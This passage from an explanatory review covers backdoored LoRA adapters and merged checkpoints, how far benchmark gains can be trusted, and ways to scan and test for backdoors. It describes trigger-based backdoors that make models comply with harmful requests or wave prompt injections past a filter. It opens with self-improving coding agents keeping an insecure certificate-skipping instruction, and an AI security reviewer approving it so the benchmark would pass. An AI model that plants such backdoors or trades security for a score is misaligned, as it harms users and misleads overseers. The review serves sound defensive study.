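The clean tasks had almost no effect because an agent that skips the check still passes them. The general security test had little more effect, since its one relevant task never mentioned HTTPS and the agents often solved it safely by chance. Only the benchmark written by people who already knew about the flaw made a real difference. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction entirely, the Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder version, and the modified Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new safe one.

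Unlike the user of a backdoored checkpoint, a developer here can read the contaminated instructions and tools. An ordinary code scanner could also flag a program that turns off certificate checks.

Automated review was less dependable while the benchmark still rewarded the flaw. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer to the Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee and told it to veto anything unsafe. In the first round, the reviewer approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the test, and the agent then solved half of the ordinary tasks insecurely. In the second round, the reviewer objected that the proposal sacrificed security for a better score, and all the solutions after that were safe.

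## Experiments with backdoored adapters and checkpoints

A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset runs the training and can compare the result with a model trained on other data. An adapter is already trained when the developer gets it, and its publisher may have adjusted it until both the benchmark score and the attack success rate were high. Several research groups have built such adapters. Most scored higher than the base model or close to a clean adapter (one without a backdoor), and a few scored slightly higher than a clean one.

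### How an adapter changes a model's output

LoRA corrects a grid of weights W by adding the product of two thin grids, B and A. Suppose one part of a model turns four numbers into four others, so that W has 16 weights. The smallest possible adapter for it has a single row A and a single column B, shown here on its side:

A = (0, 0, 1, 0)

B = (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5)

For an input x, the model now computes Wx + B(Ax). Here Ax is the third entry of x. If x is (1, 2, 0, 1), Ax is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. If x is (1, 2, 3, 1), Ax is 3, so the adapter adds 1.5 to the first output and subtracts 1.5 from the fourth.

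A determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and B determines how the output changes. An adapter can therefore leave the output unchanged for ordinary inputs and change it strongly for a few unusual ones. A real adapter contains hundreds or thousands of pairs of A and B, and their effects combine across the layers of the model.

Adapters are also quick to download. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*.

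Trying an adapter therefore takes very little effort. Programs such as vLLM can switch adapters while the base model stays loaded, so a developer with a test set needs only a short download and one more test run to try another candidate.

A publisher can also add BA to W and save the result as a complete checkpoint. The merged checkpoint computes essentially the same outputs as the base model with the adapter attached, so it keeps any backdoor the adapter had, but there is no longer a separate adapter file to remove.

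### Whether strangers' adapters find users more easily

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that people try adapters from unknown publishers because it is easy and because no adapter publisher has the standing that Meta has for models. For whole language models, the paper accepts a common objection to backdoor research, that nobody would download one from a stranger when Meta or Alibaba offers a tested one.

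As evidence, they count 4,543 adapters shared on Hugging Face for four popular language models in May 2025, about 95% of which used LoRA. A search of the site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results.

These numbers show that many people publish adapters, but they don't measure how many people use them. Most models on the hub attract almost no interest, and the same could be true of most adapters. A better test would compare downloads of adapters and whole models from publishers with no track record. The claim is plausible, since a trial that takes few resources requires less trust, but these numbers don't establish it.

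People may choose adapters for image generators without any benchmark. *Customization under Fire* (2026) describes users of sites such as Civitai picking them by preview images, titles and community ratings. An attractive preview could then persuade users to adopt an adapter, just as a high benchmark score could.

Adopters also have little information about how an adapter was made. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, examined 311 adapters and found that only 35 (11%) had fully public training data. For the rest, an adopter could not train a clean version on the same data for comparison.

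### Three different results

Papers on these attacks often say that a backdoored adapter performs well, which can mean three things. Suppose the original model sorts 78% of the support emails correctly, and an adapter without a backdoor raises that to 83%.

- **Performance preserved:** the backdoored adapter scores about 83%, like the honest one.
- **Improved over the base model:** it scores more than 78%, for example 81%, even if the honest adapter does better.
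- **Improved over an honest competitor:** it scores clearly more than 83%.

An attacker who tampers with an adapter that people already use needs only the first result, because users then won't notice a drop. The second result gives a developer a reason to adopt the adapter when there is no good alternative. A developer who tests both adapters and picks the one that scores higher will choose the backdoored one only if the attacker achieves the third result.

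*When LoRA Betrays* describes a backdoored adapter for image generators. When the prompt contains the trigger, a generator with the adapter produces the attacker's picture in 99.8% of attempts. Otherwise, it behaves like the clean model.

### One backdoor merged into many useful adapters

Liu, Zhong and colleagues wanted an attack that would work for many tasks with little effort for each. They trained a harmful adapter once, then merged its weights with those of existing useful adapters without further training. The attacker doesn't need the data used to train the useful adapters.

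Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The useful adapters improved performance on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, on medical exam questions (MedQA) or on short programming problems (MBPP). When a trigger phrase appeared, the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse ordinary requests. The table gives the results for the researchers' recommended method, averaged over the three backdoors and five kinds of adapter.

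| Model | Task | Honest adapter | Merged adapter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Commonsense | 87.53% | 84.73% | 95.76% |
| Llama | MedQA | 65.03% | 62.52% | 98.06% |
| Llama | MBPP | 43.70% | 33.99% | 99.60% |
| Mistral | Commonsense | 86.18% | 85.65% | 72.63% |
| Mistral | MedQA | 60.00% | 57.45% | 99.36% |
| Mistral | MBPP | 34.30% | 26.33% | 99.43% |

The merged adapters scored lower than the honest ones in all six rows. On commonsense reasoning this hardly matters to an adopter who has no other adapter, because Llama alone scored 70.38% and the merged adapter added more than 14 points. The programming results are much worse for the attacker, because Llama scored 43.7 with the honest adapter and nearly 10 points less with the merged one. The summary results don't include the base model's programming score, so we can't tell whether a programmer would have been better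 off with no adapter.

The averages also combine very different results. The five kinds of adapter modify different parts of the model. For one common kind, the commonsense score fell only from 87.55% to 87.01%. For a rarer kind combined with the refusal backdoor, it fell from 86.71% to 55.80%, well below the base model's score. Such drops are only a limited obstacle for an attacker, who can test the merged adapters and publish only the good ones.

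Liu, Zhong and colleagues also tried training one adapter on the useful and harmful data together. On commonsense reasoning with Llama, it scored 87.44%, almost exactly the same as the adapter without a backdoor, and its attack success rate was 99.70%. On programming, this approach scored only 16.88%. Training a useful adapter further on the harmful data lowered Llama's commonsense score to 41.28%, so even a quick check would probably show that the adapter was useless.

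Each experiment was run only once, so differences of half a point mean little. The tables also leave the attack success rate blank for honest adapters. This matters most for the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, since the model may have complied with some of them even without the backdoor.

A backdoored merged adapter that imitated Sheldon Cooper from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* scored 26.23 on a role-playing benchmark, compared with 26.79 for an adapter without a backdoor. The backdoored adapter's attack success rate was 96.40%. People who want a particular character may have only one or two adapters to choose from, so a small loss of quality would seldom deter them.

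The 2024 paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work, reports one case where a backdoored adapter outscored the clean one. Llama-2-7B solved 17.4% of the MBPP problems without an adapter and 19.8% with a clean one. With an adapter whose backdoor made answers about Joe Biden more negative, it solved 22.0%. With another, which made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, it solved 19.4%.

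The first backdoor did not necessarily improve the model's programming. If the researchers used MBPP's standard set of 500 test problems, its adapter solved 11 more problems than the honest one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the same paper's mathematics test, both backdoored adapters scored slightly below the honest one.

### When the two aims interfere

The drop to 41.28% shows what can happen when an attacker trains only for the backdoor. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *JailbreakLoRA* that earlier attacks on adapters focused on attack success and neglected better task performance, the reason people adopt adapters. They found both hard to achieve because the two aims tend to interfere during training.

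Training works by repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error. Let g₁ be that direction for the useful task and g₂ the direction for the backdoor. If the attacker trains on both at once, with small steps of size η, each step changes the error on the useful task by approximately

−η(g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

The first term always reduces the error. The second also reduces it if the two directions roughly agree, but increases it if they oppose each other. If they oppose each other strongly enough, a step that improves the backdoor makes the model worse at its task.

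JailbreakLoRA reduces conflicts between its training aims and adjusts how much weight each one gets. Its trigger makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request, which makes the model more likely to go on to comply. Wei and colleagues report that the method improves attack success by 16.0% over earlier attacks on adapters, and performance on several useful tasks by an average of 16.5%.

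Both figures compare one attack with another, so they show that attackers can do better than before, but not that an adopter would prefer a backdoored adapter to an honest one. In the LoRATK experiments, the backdoored adapter that scored 16.88% on programming would still fall well short of the honest adapter's 43.70% if its score doubled.

### Copies that sometimes beat the original

Chen and colleagues come closest to showing that a backdoored adapter can outperform a clean one. Their attacker takes someone else's public adapter and publishes an altered copy. Since the original training data is usually unavailable, the attacker generates new examples of the task, trains a strongly backdoored adapter, and blends it with the original. The blend gives the backdoored adapter less weight in the parts that matter most for the task.

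They tested this on six adapters from public sources. The table includes the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs that set off the backdoor among those without the full trigger.

| Adapter's task | Measure | Original | Backdoored copy | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a reply is safe | Accuracy | 93.10% | 95.40% | 82.43% | 6.76% |
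| General conversation | Similarity to reference text | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.17% | 34.52% |
| Masking personal details | Share masked | 95.66% | 96.25% | 76.59% | 18.18% |
| Medical advice | Rating by a language model | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.14% | 33.80% |
| Russian satirical news | Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.334 | 2.172 | 94.01% | 13.82% |
| Writing database queries | Share of valid queries | 93.55% | 93.09% | 94.47% | 25.81% |

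The copy did better than the original on three tasks and only slightly worse on the other three. The three gains are less impressive than they look. The safety judge's accuracy figures all fit a test of 261 items, which would mean the copy got only six more right than the original.

The extra training examples probably explain much of the improvement. Chen and colleagues also trained adapters without a backdoor on the examples they had generated. These scored 95.79% at judging safety and 96.25% at masking personal details, matching or beating the backdoored versions on both tasks. The original publisher could have achieved the same gain by adding those examples.

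When the researchers prepared the examples for these two tasks more carefully, the backdoored copies' scores rose to 96.17% and 97.44%, about 3 and 2 points above the originals. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker who prepares good data could create adapters that people are more likely to adopt. This seems right, and it is the most realistic way for an attacker to win a comparison. Many public adapters are made by one person with limited time, and an attacker who puts more effort into the useful task could outperform them while also adding a backdoor.

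The false trigger rates are a weakness of the attack. The conversation adapter was meant to give hostile answers only about Joe Biden, but it also gave them for about a third of the inputs without that trigger. Users would have many chances to notice something odd, although they might well put it down to bad training.

### A "lure" for users of image classifiers

In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the benchmark gain an explicit part of the attack. Their attacker publishes an add-on for an image classifier as an "accuracy-booster", and they call its claimed benefit the "lure". They assume that developers often value such a gain more than a costly security audit.

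The add-on, which is not a LoRA adapter, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and feeds extra vectors, called visual prompts, into its layers. A small network generates these vectors from each input image. They are supposed to help on clean images, but when an image contains a barely visible trigger pattern, they push the classifier towards the attacker's answer.

The researchers used a standard classifier, ViT-B/16, and trained the add-on separately for six sets of images, with 16 examples per class. The paper reports the classifier's scores without the add-on in a separate test.

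| Images | Classifier alone | With backdoored add-on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 86.16% | 91.44% | 100.00% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 94.10% | 93.28% | 100.00% |
| OxfordPets (cats and dogs) | 96.87% | 94.36% | 99.79% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 90.97% | 89.95% | 99.99% |
| DTD (textures) | 59.78% | 75.23% | 99.75% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 73.93% | 82.37% | 100.00% |

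The paper emphasises that the add-on had higher clean accuracy than the other attacks on all six sets. Compared with the classifier alone, however, accuracy rose on three sets and fell on three. The gain was largest where the classifier alone had been least accurate. A developer sorting photographs of textures would therefore have a strong reason to adopt the add-on, but one sorting pets would have a reason to reject it.

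Even on textures, a gain of 15 points over an untuned classifier doesn't show that the add-on would beat one without a backdoor. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not test a backdoor-free add-on with the same design and training examples, which might have gained just as much.

The gain also did not carry over to other images. When the researchers trained the add-on only on ImageNet100 and used it on the other five datasets, average accuracy fell from 83.13% to 81.43%, while the attack still succeeded almost every time. So an attacker who wants to offer a real improvement has to know roughly what the victim's images look like.

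The same experiments included attacks that change the weights of the whole classifier, as in a compromised checkpoint. One of these, TrojViT, scored lower than the unmodified classifier on five of the six sets, including human actions, where it reached 59.74% compared with 73.93%. Anyone who tested such a checkpoint would be unlikely to adopt it. Another whole-model attack, BadViT, beat the unmodified classifier on three sets, so these attacks don't always reduce accuracy. However, the paper reports these results for competitors of its own method, and training a whole model on very few images can hurt accuracy even without a backdoor.

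### What the experiments establish about adoption

The results differ mainly in what the researchers compared their attack with.

| Study | Preserved an honest adapter's performance | Improved over the base model | Improved over an honest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | Often, but with large losses in programming | Yes, in commonsense reasoning | Not on average |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by about 2 to 5 points | Once, possibly by chance |
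| Chen and colleagues | Yes, on six tasks | Not compared | On three of six tasks |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Not compared | On three of six image sets | Not compared |

The headline figures for JailbreakLoRA don't fit any of these columns because they measure progress over earlier attacks.

The evidence for the second column is good enough to take seriously. A backdoored adapter can make a model much better at a task, as BenchDoor's poisoned datasets also did. The evidence for the third column is much weaker, because Chen and colleagues compared their copies with whatever the original publisher had released, not with the best adapter without a backdoor that could have been made from the same examples.

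None of these experiments tested whether people would choose the backdoored adapter. Chen and colleagues did recruit 34 people, but they were measuring how well a trigger blends into ordinary text. They showed each person five pieces of text and asked which one contained a trigger. For the adapter that masks personal details, 97.1% found the original trigger, an instruction in capital letters, and 44.1% found a more natural replacement.

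### When adopters merge or train further

An adopter may combine a downloaded adapter with others or continue training it, and either step could weaken a backdoor. Liu, Zhong and colleagues merged their backdoored Llama adapters with an adapter trained to make models safer, giving the safety adapter 40% of the weight. The attack success rate fell from 99.57% to 90.55% for the medical adapter, and from 99.60% to 98.46% for the programming one. The safety adapter was not designed to remove backdoors, so the result mainly shows that adopters can't count on merging to remove one by accident.

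Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained their backdoored add-on further, for one pass on images with the trigger and random labels. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 91.44% to 2.52%. They take this as evidence that the useful and harmful functions share the same weights, so a defender can't remove the harmful function without destroying the useful one.

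The test doesn't establish that, because random labels can also ruin a model without a backdoor. An adopter would normally train on clean images with correct labels, and wouldn't know the trigger. In the BadNets experiment with Swedish traffic signs, which was closer to ordinary practice, retraining weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it.

The researchers also tried pruning, which means deleting some of a network's weights. The attack still worked almost perfectly after they deleted 90% of the add-on's weights, while a similar attack using LoRA failed once they deleted more than 60%. But about 94% of the add-on's weights were already close to zero. If the pruning removed the smallest weights first, as is common, it deleted only weights that had almost no effect.

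They describe the defender's position as a "hostage" dilemma, since removing the backdoor means losing the benefit. But an adopter who removes an add-on loses at most the gain it brought. The classifier's weights never changed, so removing the add-on returns it to 86.16% on ImageNet100, about 5 points lower, with no backdoor from that source. The email developer could also detach the stranger's adapter and go back to 78%. Someone who had downloaded the same adapter already merged into a full checkpoint would first have to find a clean copy of the original model.

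## How far a reported benchmark gain can be trusted

The researchers who built those backdoored adapters measured the gains themselves, whereas an adopter usually starts from a number that the publisher typed into a model card. That number can rise without the model getting better at the task. It can rise by chance, or because the publisher picked the best of several runs, trained the model on the test's questions or format, or left out disappointing results. Most of these can happen even when the publisher is honest.

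### Chance

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can get different scores on the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 coding-agent setups ten times, unchanged, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst runs of a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the differences, because the underlying arithmetic also varies slightly between runs. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, so a publisher who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a gain of more than three points.

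Gains on short tests are less reliable. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 mathematics test, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on small tests like this one varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They also retested several small models whose publishers had reported gains over the same base model. On AIME 2024, those gains fell within the base model's own range of scores. Changing only the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

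The email developer's five-point gain amounts to 25 more correct answers out of 500. If the two versions had sorted separate sets of emails, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The error is probably smaller here because both sorted the same emails. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain, as long as this was the only adapter the developer tried.

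### The winner's curse

Suppose the developer tries 20 adapters instead, and each of them would sort 80% of all future emails correctly. On a test of 500 emails, each score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

If 20 adapters are each right on 80% of emails in general, some will score above 80% on a test of 500 emails and some below. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or about 83.3%. On new emails, the adapter with that score will average 80%, like the other 19. With a test of only 50 emails, the best score would be about 90%.

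Even when every score is measured correctly, the highest one is likely to be partly due to luck, an effect called the winner's curse. The effect is usually smaller than in this example because real models tend to fail on the same hard items.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated how much luck inflates the winning score on 14 public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?* (November 2026). For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on that sample. They measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled the average down to suit the full 500 tasks. The table shows five of the leaderboards. Its last column counts the top entries that the test cannot reliably rank against one another.

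| Leaderboard | Tasks | Top score | Corrected score | Entries in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 of 63 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 69.81% | 67.91% | 4 of 81 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 of 81 |

Across all 14, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point. The two largest were on tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes roughly four times as many tasks.

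Xu and colleagues checked the correction method by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Those seven records may still be real improvements, since luck had probably inflated the records they broke as well. But a lead of half a point is a poor reason to choose one model over another. The correction also covers only luck in which tasks the test includes, not differences between runs, contamination, or results that publishers left out.

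### Test questions in the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in a benchmark. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rewording the benchmark questions easily defeats this search. They had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, until an overlap check no longer flagged them. Training Llama 2 13B on the reworded questions raised its MMLU score from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the same method raised its score from 28.7% to 95.3%.

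This was an extreme case, with 16 training passes over rewrites of a whole test. But Yang and colleagues also found rewrites that nobody seemed to have added deliberately. A public dataset of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured accidental contamination in Olmo 3, a more recent model with public training data. They counted a training example as a match if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They found matches for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for all of those in MBPP. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the matching pairs.

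They then tested how much such matches raise a score. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and trained them again with 500 of those examples replaced by rewrites of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Each rewritten question appeared about as often as they estimated for MBPP questions in Olmo's data. After ten passes, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the half of MuSR that had not been rewritten.

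Holding back some questions from a public benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily expose contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a different benchmark from the same field. In a separate experiment with Olmo 3, training on rewrites of MuSR raised the model's MuSR score by about 20 points but left its score on a set of detective puzzles unchanged. This is only weak evidence that it learned nothing general, because its score on those puzzles was close to chance. Training on rewrites of MBPP, by contrast, also raised its score on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what it learned was useful beyond MBPP.

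A low contamination rate in training data can also mislead adopters, because it doesn't show how many benchmark questions a model has seen. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search for training examples similar in meaning to benchmark questions, with a language model confirming each match. The developers removed only 0.09% of the later-stage training data, but the removed examples matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for matching runs of eight words, which flagged at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. The two projects used different data, so their rates don't show which search works better.

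Contamination can also come with the base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question and checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same benchmark verbatim, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a typo in the original.

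When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's 16.6-point drop may overstate or understate the inflation, because ERNIE might have solved some of those items even if it hadn't seen them, and it might have memorised others that it didn't recite.

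### Practice at the format

A model can also learn how a test works without seeing its questions. MaxxBench looks for this by slightly changing 89 familiar coding tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. In a rerun reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

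Another approach is to train every model on the task before comparing them, so that none has a head start. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* warns that the results for reasoning tasks then depend heavily on which training examples the tester chooses.

A gain that comes from learning the answer format can still be useful to an adopter. If the email adapter gained its five points by teaching the model to reply with one of the company's urgency labels and nothing else, the product would benefit, even though the model would not understand emails any better.

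### Private tests and public rankings

Publishers can test many versions of a model and report only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Arena, which rates models using people's votes. Arena let companies test versions privately and publish only the result for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release.

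To see how much testing several versions could raise a rating, the researchers submitted the same model twice. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models rated in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The paper also includes a simulation of the advantage, but its figures are inconsistent. A summary box gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

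Arena replied that the simulation relied on an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, not on Arena's data. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this advantage would shrink as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical submissions overlapped. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, adds that the simulation confuses picking the luckiest version with picking the best one.

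That distinction matters to adopters, because a version that won by being better will still be better after they download it. Arena's estimate of 11 points for luck alone is also the more believable one, because it used real votes. But both sides had something at stake. Arena was defending its own leaderboard, and several employees of Cohere, whose models compete on it, co-wrote the paper.

The criticism that the rankings are unfair is still reasonable even if luck adds little to the scores. A company that tests 27 versions has more chances to find a good one than a company that tests one, so their ranks aren't directly comparable. Arena said any provider could submit several versions. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten at once, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

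A publisher might also change a model's rank by entering other models, which Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues call strategic nomination in *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026). Arena's rating method in effect rewards a high average win rate against the other models on the leaderboard. If model A beats model C 80% of the time and its rival B beats C only 60% of the time, adding copies of C helps A more than B.

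Fleisig and colleagues tried this on about 100,000 stored Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though most models moved between one and seven places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest jump from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average jump. They did not try the attack on the live site, where Arena could refuse the copies. Arena's main text leaderboard also has more than 5 million votes.

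Rankings can be fragile even without extra entries. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three of 57,477 votes changed which model came first in one set of Arena data. They had picked the most influential votes, so the result mainly shows how narrow the lead was.

### Private tests, reruns and clean baselines

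A private test protects against contamination as long as its questions stay private. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its scored items secret and publishes only examples, so outsiders can't rerun the test to confirm a score. The email developer avoids that problem by owning the test. But privacy doesn't prevent the winner's curse, which would affect scores on the developer's 500 emails as much as scores on a public leaderboard. A developer with 20 adapters could use half of the emails to choose one and the other half to measure its gain.

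An independent rerun can reveal mistakes in the publisher's testing, as it did with Reflection 70B, or confirm a gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models trained on worked examples and found that the improvements generally held up, unlike many of those from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

For datasets, the adopter also has to consider luck in training. A single good result might not recur if the adopter trained the model again on the same data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives the number of training runs needed to detect a gain. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the calculation is approximately

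runs ≈ 16 × (5 / gain in points)²

Detecting a five-point gain takes 16 training runs, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 100. These numbers don't apply to a finished adapter, because its weights are fixed and only the testing varies.

A reported gain also depends on the score it is compared with. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight gave scores from rerunning the rival models under the same conditions, while 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Eight included testing by an outside group. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed gains from reinforcement learning. The replicators found that the papers' scores for the original models were much too low, which made the gains look bigger.

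An adopter can avoid this by testing the base model and the artifact on the same questions, with the same instructions and settings, after making a fair effort to get the best performance from the base model. For a dataset, a better baseline is the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data.

These checks can show that a gain is real, but none of them tests for hidden behaviour. The BenchDoor models got better at labelling ordinary tweets but also had a backdoor. Rerunning the ordinary test would have confirmed the gain without revealing the backdoor.

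## What testing and scanning can find

An adopter can look for a backdoor by scanning the files, running the model on specially chosen inputs, or analyzing the weights. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on backdoors that they or other researchers planted, so success rates against real attackers are unknown.

### Scanning the files

A file scan needs only the downloaded files and can finish before anyone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence against code hidden in model files or their metadata.

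An adopter can also check whether a file is the expected size. Suppose an adapter corrects 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, using two thin grids for each, one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows. At two bytes per number, the file should take up about 8.4 megabytes. A much larger file may contain something besides the adapter, and a much smaller one can't contain all of it.

These checks can catch the kinds of attack that Düzgün and others have found on public hubs, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights. The hubs' own scanners missed several of those attacks.

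### Running the model on chosen inputs

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle tested whether an adopter could detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Lelle's adapters turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter that labels each message as harmless or as a prompt injection, which is a message that tries to make an AI system follow an outsider's instructions.

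Lelle trained the adapters on 546 public examples, plus copies of some injections with a trigger added in front and the label changed to "harmless". The trigger was a reference to an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". An adapter trained with 25 of these poisoned examples let through all 60 test injections when the trigger was placed in front of them. Its accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as an adapter trained without the poisoned examples.

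Lelle then tried other phrases in place of the trigger and repeated the experiment with a Llama model. The table shows how often each kind of phrase got an injection through one backdoored adapter for each model.

| Text in front of the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 22% |
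| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 43% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 45% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to react to "RFC" and a number, not to citations in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalization, because language models read text in short pieces called tokens. The Llama adapter learned from the same examples but reacted to phrases beginning with lowercase "per". These got injections through 89% of the time, compared with 6% for phrases that didn't begin with those letters. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked. A tester who knew exactly how an attacker had poisoned the data still couldn't be sure which phrases would set off the backdoor.

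Lelle's behavioural detector puts 21 phrases, one at a time, in front of known injections and records how often each phrase gets them through. It then calculates

outlier gap = highest success rate − average success rate

For a clean Qwen adapter, the gap between the most successful phrase's rate and the average across phrases was about 0.02. For the adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples, one phrase worked every time and the average was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. The average success rate is a second warning sign because it rises when many phrases trigger the backdoor.

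Lelle calibrated the detector on 4 clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones. It caught all 30 without the exact trigger when its phrases included other RFC citations. With no RFC citations, it caught 25 using the gap and 26 using the average, and missed only adapters with weaker backdoors. It raised no false alarms, but only because Lelle had set the thresholds just high enough to clear all 4 clean adapters.

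Without adjustment, the same thresholds also correctly classified seven adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B and four for Llama. Only two of those 11 were clean, so the result is better evidence that the detector catches backdoors on other models than that it avoids false alarms.

A second trigger, a sentence of mostly common words claiming an administrator's authorisation, was much harder to detect. It got 79% of injections through on average, but unrelated phrases almost never activated the backdoor. When none of the detector's phrases resembled the trigger, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.029, above Lelle's original threshold of 0.025, so the detector would have raised a false alarm. The average success rate clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters.

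The developer with the email adapter could run a similar test by inserting each supplier's name in turn into emails that staff have marked urgent. With, say, 300 suppliers and 50 emails, that would take 15,000 short runs. It would expose a backdoor triggered by a supplier's name, but not one triggered by an unusual phrase in the signature. Behavioural testing requires a good guess about both the trigger and the wrong answer the attacker wants.

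### Analyzing the weights

Analyzing an adapter's weights doesn't require guessing the trigger. Lelle's adapters change 196 grids of weights in the Qwen model. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the grid's dimensions, and then measured how much those sizes varied within an adapter. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

On Qwen 1.5B, the measure ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for backdoored ones (in units of 0.0001). It identified all 30 backdoored adapters, including those the behavioural detector had missed.

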